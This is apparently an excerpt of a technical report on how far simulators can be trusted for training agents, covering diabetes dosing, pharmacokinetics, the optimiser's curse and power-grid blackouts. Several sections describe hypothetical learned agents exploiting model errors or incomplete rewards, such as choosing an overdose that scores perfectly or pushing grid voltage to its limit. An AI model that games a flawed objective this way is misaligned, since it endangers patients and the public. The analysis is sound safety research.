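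The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a similar framework to device makers in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which applies to physics-based and mechanistic models. For drugs, the newest guideline is M15, from ICH, an international council of regulators and drug companies. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2026. The US version, FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), came out in June and is not binding.

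M15 borrows some of its concepts from V&V 40. Before using a model, a drug developer writes down:

- the question of interest, which the model is supposed to help answer;
- the context of use, meaning the model's role and the other evidence available;
- the model influence, or how much weight the decision gives to the model;
- the consequence of a wrong decision, which takes in both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.

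The last two together give the model risk, and a higher risk requires stronger evidence. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose piperacillin doses. If a specialist reviews each dose alongside a blood measurement, the model's influence might be low or medium. If an agent sets doses from the model's predictions alone, the influence is high, because M15 generally gives that rating when a decision has no other support. The second use needs stronger evidence even though the equations and the patients are the same.

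M15 also separates validation, which compares a model as a whole with data and prior knowledge, from applicability, which concerns whether the data and the model are adequate for each intended use. It treats risk as a property of the question rather than the model. Calling a simulator "validated" is therefore incomplete without stating its intended use.

These procedures work best when people can state the question in advance. M15 recommends writing a plan before the analysis and making a separate assessment for each question. The procedures suit reinforcement learning poorly because training uses the model to evaluate every plan the agent tries, including many that no one would have thought to list.

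### What the FDA accepted in 2008

The best-known case of a regulator relying on a simulator is the UVA/Padova model of type 1 diabetes. The FDA accepted the simulator on 18 January 2008, according to *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022). On 17 April that year, the FDA permitted a clinical trial of an artificial pancreas, in which a program reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) explains that the FDA based this permission entirely on simulated tests.

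The FDA accepted the simulator only as a replacement for animal trials in preclinical testing, the stage before a treatment reaches people, and only for programs that control insulin delivery. Kovatchev and colleagues, who developed it, wrote that it was premature to speak of an FDA approval label. They also warned that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in patients, and that simulation can't replace clinical trials. The artificial pancreas still had to pass a supervised trial in people, which could reveal an error in the simulator before patients used the device at home.

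The simulator has been very useful in that role. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, a 2018 review, nobody had used animal experiments to design artificial-pancreas programs since the simulator's acceptance. Cobelli reports that one research consortium submitted 140 versions of such programs, from about 16 projects, for simulated testing.

The list of treatments has grown. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the simulator as accepted for certain insulin treatments, such as the artificial pancreas, new forms of insulin and glucose sensors. The simulated trial of one sensor, the Dexcom G5, combined different bodies with different habits, such as how often a person checks a reading, to make 40,000 cases. In 2016 the FDA allowed patients to use the sensor's readings to choose insulin doses without a confirming blood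 test.

#### What the checks covered

Kovatchev and colleagues compared the virtual patients with real ones. The simulator had to reproduce how the strength of insulin's effect varies across the population, the glucose traces of children in a clinical trial, and the traces of adults in whom researchers had deliberately caused a moderate drop in glucose. The sensor model had to produce errors like those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients.

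They also simulated events that no ethical trial could include. In one, a faulty pump empties its 300-unit reservoir at full speed, and the glucose of a highly insulin-sensitive virtual patient falls from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes. Such a result helps an engineer decide how quickly an alarm must sound, but it can't be checked against a real patient. At very high insulin levels, the equations can also give the impossible results that Pompa and colleagues reported.

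The developers relied partly on judgement to create the virtual patients. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain that in 2008 reliable data on how the parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The developers kept that pattern of variation and shifted some of the averages, for instance by assuming that people with diabetes produce more glucose at rest. They then adjusted the virtual adults further to create virtual children and adolescents.

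#### What was missing

The most important limit is the number of meals. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted both the 2008 and the 2013 versions for a single meal only. They warn that simulating several meals is possible but would give unrealistic results, because a virtual patient's parameters never change. In real people, insulin works better at some times of day than others. The week-long simulations used in reinforcement learning therefore go well beyond the scenario the FDA accepted.

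*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports that, in trials of the artificial pancreas, real patients had low glucose much more often than the virtual patients in the simulator's first version. The trials exposed this error, as validation should, but until the 2013 correction the accepted model understated the treatment's most immediate danger.

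The 2017 version added daily variation, including the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*, concluded that this extended the simulator's validity from a single meal to a single day. Not all researchers use that version. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used the latest commercial release at the time, which assumes no daily variation in insulin sensitivity.

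*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator also doesn't model how physical activity affects glucose, and so tests its method in a different simulator that does. *DiabAgent* (2026) introduces another alternative, DiabetSim, which covers activity, illness and day-to-day changes in insulin sensitivity. These additions show which conditions researchers consider important, but each added equation needs its own comparison with patient data.

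#### Whether copies inherit the status

Most machine-learning researchers use simglucose rather than the original program or the commercial one. Simglucose, which Xie (2018) offers for research only in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*, reimplements the 2008 version with 30 virtual patients instead of 300. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* gives a practical reason for choosing it: the proprietary program only accepts algorithms built in a particular engineering software package.

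| Version | Daily variation | Virtual patients | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 original | no | 300 | FDA accepted it for preclinical tests with a single meal |
| 2013 original | no | 300 | same |
| 2017 original | yes | 300 | developers consider it valid for a single day |
| Commercial release 3.2 | no | about 30 | a product based on the original |
| simglucose | no | 30 | for research only |

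Papers often associate the copy with the FDA. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the simulator "FDA-approved" and mentions its 300 patients, but describes experiments on a customised implementation with 30. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same label for work based on the open-source program. The label is wrong because the FDA accepted the original simulator without approving it, and the copy is a different program.

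The FDA's acceptance of the original simulator doesn't extend to a copy. A faithful translation of the equations may well give nearly the same predictions, and anyone could test this by running both programs on the same patients and meals. That would verify the copy, but each use of the model still needs its own evidence. The FDA accepted the original as a test for a finished controller on its way to a human trial. A researcher who trains an agent in simglucose uses the model to choose among a vast number of controllers. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and builds a new simulator from the same family of equations that also covers type 2 diabetes.

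### Truth and adequacy

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean proving that a model is true, which is a stronger sense than engineers use. Such proof is possible in mathematics, where the rules contain everything relevant, but a natural system is open, so unmeasured influences can always enter it.

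Agreement with data doesn't show that a model is correct, because two errors can cancel each other and several different models can fit the same observations. For example, Pompa and colleagues fitted three simulators to one person's glucose curve, and the simulators' estimates of the insulin behind it differed more than threefold. Oreskes and her co-authors accepted that successful predictions give some support to a model, but objected to words like "validated" because the public hears them as a guarantee.

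The philosopher Wendy Parker has since argued that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, not by whether it is true. On her view, adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how well the model represents its subject. A map that leaves out hills may be good enough for planning a drive but dangerous for planning a hike.

An imperfect model can still be useful for comparing two programs. In *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rewritten version of the insulin-dosing program Trio behaves like the old one. They ran both versions on the 30 simulated patients in simglucose, with the same meals and sensor noise. Both kept glucose in the target range 84.9% of the time. Simglucose leaves out illness and hydration, as the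 researchers acknowledge, but its errors affect both versions, so many of them cancel in the comparison.

The simulated patients didn't trigger every difference between the programs, so Screven and colleagues also replayed real users' records, starting from moments when the two programs had disagreed. Their replay method attributes every unexplained change in a person's glucose, whether from food, stress or a bad sensor, to a single added quantity, and gives both programs the same series of values for it. They don't use the method to predict anyone's actual glucose. It can be adequate for comparing two nearly identical programs but useless for choosing a new patient's dose.

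Parker's standard is more practical than proof, but it is hard to meet when training an agent. The model must be accurate about every policy that might score highest, or at least not overestimate its performance by much, whereas comparing two known programs only requires the model to be right about the difference between them.

### Why fitting doesn't remove model error

Statisticians have a standard way to write down the gap between a model and reality. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed it in 2001:

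$$z = \rho\,\eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is an observation made under conditions $x$, such as a drug dose. The model predicts $\eta(x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for adjustable parameters such as the rate of clearance. People often set the scaling factor $\rho$ to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is random measurement error. The model error $\delta(x)$ is the important addition, because it remains even with the best possible parameters and can change with the conditions.

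Anyone who leaves out $\delta$ will push the error into $\theta$ instead. In 2014 Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan demonstrated the consequences with what they called a simple machine. The machine turns effort $x$ into work. The model says that the work is $\theta x$, where $\theta$ is the machine's efficiency, but the real machine loses more to friction as the effort rises:

$$\text{work} = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + x/20}$$

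The true efficiency is 0.65. Fitting the straight line to eleven accurate measurements at efforts between 0.2 and 4 gives a best value for $\theta$ of about 0.56. Standard statistical methods give an uncertainty of less than 0.003 either way, so the analyst would be confident in a wrong answer. More measurements in the same range would narrow the uncertainty interval without moving it towards 0.65.

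The fitted line looks good inside the tested range, and at an effort of 4 it is only 4% too high. At 6 it is 13% too high, and at 20 it predicts 11.3 units of work when the machine delivers 6.5. The fitted value of $\theta$ is the one that best compensates for friction at low effort, and it doesn't describe the machine at higher effort.

Including $\delta$ helps, but only partly. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that follows the data where there are any. It predicts well between the measurements and gives a much wider, more realistic interval for the efficiency. Beyond the measurements, the curve usually returns to zero, and its uncertainty depends mostly on what the analyst assumed. Data from one range can't supply physical knowledge about another, and Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan came close to the true efficiency only after adding such knowledge, for example that a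 machine does no work without effort and that losses increase with effort.

### A dose outside the data

The same mistake can be dangerous when a prediction sets a dose. The liver removes some drugs with enzymes that can handle only so much at a time. When the concentration is low, removal keeps pace with it. As the enzymes become fully occupied, removal levels off at a maximum rate $V_{\max}$:

$$\text{removal rate} = \frac{V_{\max}\,C}{K_m + C}$$

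$C$ is the concentration, and $K_m$ is the concentration at which removal runs at half its maximum. Suppose $V_{\max}$ is 500 mg a day and $K_m$ is 4 mg/L, which are close to typical figures for the epilepsy drug phenytoin. With a steady daily dose $D$, the concentration settles where removal equals the dose:

$$C = \frac{K_m D}{V_{\max} - D}$$

A patient who takes 300 mg a day reaches a steady concentration of $4 \times 300 / 200 = 6$ mg/L. Suppose a developer knows only that result and assumes that concentration rises in proportion to dose. This linear model implies a clearance of $300/6 = 50$ litres a day, and therefore a dose of $50 \times 15 = 750$ mg a day to reach a target of 15 mg/L.

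| Daily dose (mg) | Linear model (mg/L) | True concentration (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 310 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 350 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| 395 | 7.9 | 15.0 |
| 450 | 9.0 | 36.0 |
| 750 | 15.0 | rises without limit |

The right dose is about 395 mg. At 750 mg, at least 250 mg more enters the body each day than the liver can remove, so the drug accumulates for as long as treatment continues. If the drug spreads through 50 litres, the concentration passes the target in just over a day and reaches about 51 mg/L after a week.

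Between 290 and 310 mg, the linear model is wrong by about 5%, which ordinary laboratory error could hide. A developer could test it on hundreds of patients at those doses and report excellent agreement. A single test at 350 mg would reveal the problem, so the number of tests matters less than whether they include doses like the ones the model will recommend.

Knowing the right equation reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If this patient's maximum rate were 450 mg a day instead of 500, the "right" dose of 395 mg would produce a concentration of 29 mg/L, almost twice the target. Doctors therefore raise such doses in small steps and measure in between. An agent trained in the linear simulator has no incentive to do this, because it earns a perfect score at 750 mg. Further training only makes it choose that dose more consistently.

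### The optimiser's curse

In the drug example the developer had one wrong equation, but searching for the best plan can mislead even when a model's errors are random and average out to zero. The plan with the highest predicted score is likely to be one whose score the model overestimated, because overestimating a plan's score raises its rank. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

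Suppose several plans all have a true value of zero, and the model's predictions are off by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted score among three plans is 0.85 on average. It rises to 1.54 with ten plans, 2.51 with a hundred and 3.85 with ten thousand, although the true value of the top-scoring plan is still zero. A person comparing three timetables for a motorway junction would hardly notice the effect, but reinforcement learning may try thousands of policies.

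If the errors are similar for every plan, this only inflates expectations, but if some plans have larger errors, the search favours those plans. Suppose there are twenty equally good plans, ten familiar ones whose scores are typically off by 1 and ten unfamiliar ones whose scores are typically off by 5. The best familiar plan scores 1.5 on average, and the best unfamiliar one 7.7. Even if each unfamiliar plan is really 3 points worse, the best of them still scores 4.7 on average and will usually be chosen, giving a result 3 points worse than a familiar plan would.

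Predictions tend to be least accurate where nobody has tested them, so an optimiser with no information about the validated range will often leave it. The simulated errors are less tidy than in this example. Similar policies share most of their errors, so the number of policies has less effect. But reinforcement learning repeatedly makes small changes that raise the score, rather than sampling policies at random. If the model's predictions become steadily more optimistic in some direction, training can move the policy a long way in that direction.

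Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount each prediction according to how unreliable it is. If the true values of plans vary around an average with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and predictions have errors with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, then the best estimate of a plan's value keeps only this fraction of its predicted advantage over the average:

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

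With both at 1, half of the advantage remains. With the error at 5, less than 4% remains, and the unfamiliar plans lose most of their appeal. But the calculation requires $\sigma_e$ outside the validated range, where nobody has measured it.

### Error in the states the new policy visits

A result from the theory of reinforcement learning makes the problem more exact. Let $J(\pi)$ again be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns, here in the real system, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the same quantity in the model. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $e(s,a)$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to any event at the next step. If the reward at one step can vary by at most $R$, and $\gamma$ is the usual weight on later steps, then:

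$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_\pi}\big[e(s,a)\big]$$

The average on the right is over $\mu_\pi$, the situations the new policy encounters and the actions it takes in the real system, not over the situations used to test the model. The factor in front grows with the length of the task because a small mistake about the next step affects the steps that follow.

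With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 99. If the model's error averages 0.001 over the states a policy visits, its estimate of that policy's reward is off by at most 0.1. If a new policy spends a tenth of its time in states where the error is 0.2, the average error rises to 0.021 and the bound to 2.1. The estimate can't be off by more than 1 anyway, so this bound gives no assurance.

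The new policy's errors are not completely unknown if it stays near the tested conditions. Suppose the tests found an average error $\bar e$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e] \le \bar e + \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{test}})}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures distance from the test conditions, whereas the work on reward hacking used it to measure distance from a reference policy. With $\bar e = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.002$, a policy that concentrates on a fifth of the tested situations has a $\chi^2$ of 4. Its average error could be as high as 0.005, and the bound on the reward rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the policy does anything that the tests never covered, $\chi^2$ is infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues note that researchers already use similar penalties with learned models, which may fail on unfamiliar data.

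The bound describes the worst case, so a policy that exceeds it in theory can still do well in practice. Many model errors have no effect on the reward. A traffic model that misjudges the speed of cars on an otherwise empty stretch of road may still predict every dangerous gap correctly. A policy can also do badly when the model's average error is small but the model is wrong in the few situations that matter.

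Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found that more accurate models did not always lead to better plans. Wang trained four models to predict the surroundings of a simulated robot, which had to cross an arena without hitting twelve obstacles, four of them moving, and used the same planning method with each model. The most accurate model had half the prediction error of the least accurate, but the plans based on it earned about the same reward. A set of three models working together also predicted better than the least accurate model, but its plans ended in collisions 38% of the time, compared with 14% for the least accurate model.

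Wang found that penalising plans for which the model's predictions were uncertain raised collisions from 26% to 34%. Wang measured uncertainty by how much several models disagreed, and they disagreed mostly in places that were hard to predict, where the robot was seldom about to hit something. Penalising plans that came close to an obstacle reduced collisions to 1%.

The experiment used learned models and a robot that could see only part of its surroundings, and Wang reports that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when the agent observes everything. The result still gives reason not to judge a mechanistic model by its average error. In the drug example, the model could have a small average error on a test set with a thousand patients near 300 mg and one at 450 mg, even though that one patient's data would provide most of the information about safety.

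### When people respond to the policy

Everything above assumes that the real system follows fixed rules, so that better measurements would bring the model closer to it. But people can change their behaviour once they learn what a policy does. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic models in 1976. Those models contained relationships estimated from past data, which reflect what people did under past policies.

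Lucas discussed the link between inflation and unemployment. In the data of the time, unemployment tended to be lower in years with higher inflation, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise. But once workers and firms expect the higher prices, they build them into wages, and much of the gain in employment disappears. The estimated relationship could therefore describe the past accurately and still mislead a government that acted on it.

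Traffic models have the same problem. The time gap in the Intelligent Driver Model describes how Germans drove among other human drivers. An agent might learn that automated cars can prevent jams by leaving much longer gaps. But if drivers in the next lane discover that these cars always give way, they may start cutting in front of them, which would undo the effect. More precise data on today's drivers wouldn't reveal this, because none of them has yet driven near such a car.

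Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and how they form expectations, hoping that these change less than habits do. A traffic simulator could similarly include drivers who learn. The developer would then need evidence about how real drivers learn, and the best source is a trial of the new policy, starting with a few cars.

Insulin software already has this problem. Users of the insulin program Trio adjust their personal settings over weeks and months until it works well for them. If a bug misstates the effect of insulin, they will have compensated for it without knowing. Screven and colleagues explain that correctly fixing the bug can then cause an overdose, because the old settings remain in place. In one part of the program, a correction that changes an internal ratio from 1.0 to 0.5 would double the dose.

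To imitate this in simglucose, they adjusted the settings of virtual patients who had too many low readings under the old program, then kept those settings while testing the new program. The simulation can therefore show what happens on the first day after an update, before anyone has reacted, but it has no equations for how users would then change their settings.

Screven and colleagues give different advice for different types of bug. They recommend immediately repairing errors in basic facts, such as how much insulin is still active in the body, because every other calculation depends on those facts. In the parts that estimate a person's sensitivity or forecast glucose, they deliberately kept most of the old behaviour, including confirmed bugs, and they recommend introducing corrections slowly while monitoring the users.

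## What happened when power grids behaved in ways their models did not predict?

Grid operators simulate their networks every day, and after a large disturbance investigators compare the simulations with recordings from the equipment. Few other fields have as full a public record of trusted models failing in use. People ran the grids described here with conventional software, and no learned agent caused any of the events, but the models were still wrong or incomplete.

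### Western North America, August 1996

On the afternoon of 10 August 1996, a 500 kV line in the Pacific Northwest sagged towards a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to neighbouring lines, and voltages in the area fell. Five minutes later, thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to shut down one after another, and the power flowing between north and south started to swing about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and after 75 seconds the lines between Oregon and California disconnected. The western grid broke into four pieces, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

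Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, replayed the sequence of failures in the standard model western utilities used for planning and operation. In the simulation, the swings died away, voltages didn't sink as they had in reality, and frequency fell only 60% as far as it actually had. An engineer who had tested the same failures in advance would probably have concluded that the grid could survive them.

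Engineers describe such swings by their damping ratio $\zeta$. From one swing to the next, the size $A$ changes by the factor

$$\frac{A_{n+1}}{A_n} = \exp\left(\frac{-2\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right)$$

The swings shrink when the ratio is positive and grow when it is negative. Just before the break-up, the recorded ratio was −7.62%, so each swing was about 60% larger than the one before.

Kosterev and colleagues had to make five changes before the simulation resembled the recordings:

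- The old model assumed that a large direct-current link to California would carry constant power. The real link's controls reached their limits as voltages fell, and the link joined in the oscillation.
- The old model left out the automatic controls that raised output at three hydroelectric plants and so put more load on lines that were already under stress.
- Large steam plants in the model raised their output as soon as the frequency fell, whereas real ones may take minutes.
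- The old model left out controls and limits on several plants along the lower Columbia River, which gave less support to the voltage than it predicted.
- Customers' demand in the model behaved like a constant current. On that Saturday much of it came from the motors in air conditioners and irrigation equipment.

After the first four changes, the simulated grid was still more stable than the real one, and only the change to demand closed the gap:

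| Stage | Recorded | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After plants raise output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

The match is close, but the engineers chose the mix of motors and other loads after seeing the recordings. A different mix might have fitted as well and given different predictions for the next disturbance. Utilities adopted the changes only as an interim measure. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), western power plants then had to undergo performance tests, with updates every five years, to supply data for checking the models. The updates matter because, as Allen and Kosterev (2013) point out in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, new generators and new kinds of demand change the real system, and many small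 discrepancies between the model and the system add up to a large one.

### Solar plants near Odessa, Texas

At 11:21 on 9 May 2021, a component failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa and caused a short circuit. A circuit breaker cleared the fault within a twentieth of a second, and voltages recovered almost at once. The damaged plant's output fell by 192 MW, while solar plants up to 200 miles away cut theirs by 1,112 MW.

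According to *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its regional partner Texas RE, these solar plants cut their output because of the controls and protective functions in their inverters. The fault itself didn't force any of them off the grid. Inverters are the electronics that turn a solar panel's direct current into alternating current, and conventional grid simulations don't represent them in enough detail to show this behaviour. Electromagnetic transient simulations are more detailed and follow the voltage wave itself. NERC and Texas RE argued that such simulations could have exposed every one of these problems before the plants connected, but few developers had run them.

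A second disturbance in 2022 cast doubt on that remedy. ERCOT (2022), the Texas grid operator, counted 14 solar sites that together lost 1,709 MW, and nine of them had also lost output in 2021. ESIG's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* reports that none of the models for about 1,700 MW of the plants involved, including the detailed ones, could reproduce what the plants did. More detailed equations didn't help because the models described the wrong equipment. TRC's *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance* lists the defects NERC found, including generic library models that didn't match the real controls, wrong parameter values, missing protective functions and a lack of quality checks.

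Fixing one problem could also expose another. A site that ERCOT calls Plant B lost 150 MW in 2021 when its inverters fell out of step with the grid and a protective function shut them down. Engineers disabled that function, but in 2022 the plant lost 133 MW through a different one, which reacts to sudden jumps in the timing of the voltage. They disabled that one too. For another common fault, the manufacturer wrote new inverter software. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* notes that the detailed models would then need changing to match, so a newly corrected model could soon be out of date.

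The solar plants had also passed a formal test of acceptability. A NERC standard defined a range of voltages within which a plant's voltage protection must not disconnect it, and owners had to document that their settings complied. Auditors checked the documents but not how the plants performed, and plants kept disconnecting at voltages within that range. Some owners could not say what equipment their settings protected, because they had chosen those settings only to comply with the standard.

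### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people lost power when the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by the association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E), calls the event the first of its kind in Europe. Voltages rose too high, whereas engineers have mostly worried about voltages that fall too low. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) notes that wind and solar plants must stay connected through a sudden voltage drop, but that researchers had paid far less attention to a rise.

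A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which pushes the voltage up, so other equipment has to absorb it. Spanish wind and solar plants did absorb some, but in a fixed proportion to their output and regardless of the voltage. For a plant with active output $P$ and power factor $\text{pf}$, the amount is

$$Q = P \tan(\arccos \text{pf})$$

With a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for every megawatt it produces. When output falls by 500 MW, absorption falls by about 100 MVAr and the voltage rises, even if it is already high. A plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power altogether.

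The trouble began half an hour earlier with two periods of oscillation. Operators followed a procedure that the French and Spanish grid companies had agreed on for handling oscillations. They reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but the power was now spread over more lines, each carrying less, and voltages rose, though they stayed within the permitted range.

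ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise as large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
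| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Overvoltage relays disconnected these plants. Such a relay opens a switch when the voltage it measures passes a set threshold. Each trip removed some absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage at other plants' relays. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr just before their transformer tripped.

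When the relay tripped, the nearby 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, 4.5% above nominal. This was within the normal European limit of 420 kV, and Spain's rules allowed up to 435 kV. But the relay was on the 220 kV side of the transformer, whose fixed setting made the voltage there higher relative to nominal. The relay tripped without delay at 10% above nominal. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2026) traces this detail through the panel's report and focuses on it because control rooms generally monitor the transmission voltage, not the voltage at the relay.

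Spain had equipment, called reactors, that could have lowered the voltage, and 58% of the reactor capacity was connected when the rise began. Someone had to decide to connect the rest and do it by hand, which the panel concluded was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only automatic equipment could have limited the rise in that time. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation and a falling frequency, and it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

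Companies disagree about who failed to control the voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, stated that the conventional plants it had scheduled were enough for dynamic voltage control. The panel found that several large plants had met their reactive-power reference less than 75% of the time, which the operator checked only afterwards. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, emphasises that the number of scheduled voltage-controlling units was the lowest of the year. On either account, planning relied on an assumption about how plants would respond, and several did not respond that way.

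Red Eléctrica reported more inertia on the day of the Iberian blackout than ENTSO-E recommends, although some early commentators blamed the blackout on low inertia, which lets the frequency fall faster. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the European grid. The Iberian grid would have met a criterion that required a minimum amount of inertia that day.

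### Could the models in use have shown the cascade?

Control rooms commonly check the N-1 rule with static contingency analysis, which calculates where voltages and flows settle after each loss. It can show the voltage on the 400 kV grid after the Granada plants disconnect, but not that this voltage will trip other plants' relays, because it doesn't include those relays. Most studies of cascading failures trace how failures spread through overloaded lines, but in Spain the lines were lightly loaded.

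The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but the panel's static models later accounted for only 3 to 4 kV of that rise. Missing data may be part of the reason. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes the panel's difficulty in getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and grid operators could not see or control most of them.

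Dynamic simulations, which follow the grid from moment to moment, can represent this kind of cascade if they include the relays and the plants' controls. Albustami and Taha showed this on a synthetic grid of 2,000 nodes. In their first version, which they built largely from the standard data for that grid, one plant's voltage reached 1.0999996 times nominal, just under its relay's threshold of 1.10, and nothing tripped. None of 57 simulations of this version and its variants led to a collapse. They then changed ten features to resemble Spain more closely, for example by adding more wind and solar power and a surplus of reactive power, and reduced wind and solar output by 708 MW over 48 seconds. This time the area collapsed. They repeated the run with one change at a time:

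| Version | Large plants tripped before separation | Time until the area separates |
|---|---|---|
| All features included | 16 | 19 s |
| Output stays constant | 0 | does not separate |
| Plants control their own voltage | 0 | does not separate |
| Tripped plants' absorption replaced | 6 | 55 s |
| Plants have no overvoltage relays | 0 | 84 s, and the area survives |

The last row matters most to anyone who relies on a simulator. Without the relays, no large plant disconnects, and the area keeps running after it separates. In the full version, the typical transmission voltage near the plants is equivalent to only 414 kV on a 400 kV grid when the first plant's relay picks up.

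The simulation demonstrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct the actual event. The researchers modelled a grid other than Spain's and chose its features knowing what had happened. The first simulated trip comes after 15 seconds instead of 57, and plants then disconnect faster than they did in reality. The experiment shows that existing simulation methods can produce such a cascade, but not that Spanish operators could have predicted the real one. EPRI notes that no public report identifies the simulation tools the Spanish control room had or describes how they performed.

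There had been warnings, though, including Spanish voltages that repeatedly exceeded their limits and plants that disconnected because of high voltage. The panel recommended that operators check plants' protection settings, investigate ordinary disconnections before they contribute to a large one, and share data for a common European model after major events. It also recommended that wind and solar plants control voltage and that reactors switch automatically.

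### An agent that stays within the limits

Suppose a specification uses voltages from a power-flow model of the 400 kV grid and accepts anything up to 420 kV. The Granada substation was at 417.9 kV just before the transformer tripped, so it would have met this specification. An agent trained on the specification would have had no reason to avoid that state.

A learned agent might even have sought out high voltage. For the same power, a higher voltage means a lower current, so running a line at 418 kV instead of 400 kV cuts its resistive losses by about 8%. An agent that is rewarded for reducing losses, and receives no penalty below 420 kV, would tend to run the grid close to that limit, where a small disturbance can trip a relay.

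Keeping the agent close to human practice helped with incomplete objectives in the traffic and glucose experiments, but it would offer little protection here, because Spanish operators reached the dangerous state by following an agreed procedure. Human ratings wouldn't necessarily help either, since a rater who saw only the transmission voltages would have had the same information as the model.

A better criterion would measure how far each plant's relay is from its threshold and whether automatic controls can act before it trips. Albustami and Taha developed a fast approximate test of this kind. In the version of their grid that resembles Spain, it flagged all 33 events that caused further trips in full simulation, along with 11 that did not. But the test needs data that control rooms often lack. Across 185 events on four other test grids, it could declare 110 safe with measurements from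 the relay side of the transformers, but none with only transmission-side measurements. In the latter case, the grid's safety is unknown, even though its state would have seemed acceptable from the transmission voltage alone.

### What learned grid controllers train on

Many researchers train grid agents in Grid2Op or in environments built on it, such as RL2Grid. For each five-minute step, Grid2Op solves the power-flow equations for a steady state. It disconnects a line after several consecutive steps of overload, or immediately if the overload is extreme, so an agent can learn to prevent a cascade of overloaded lines.

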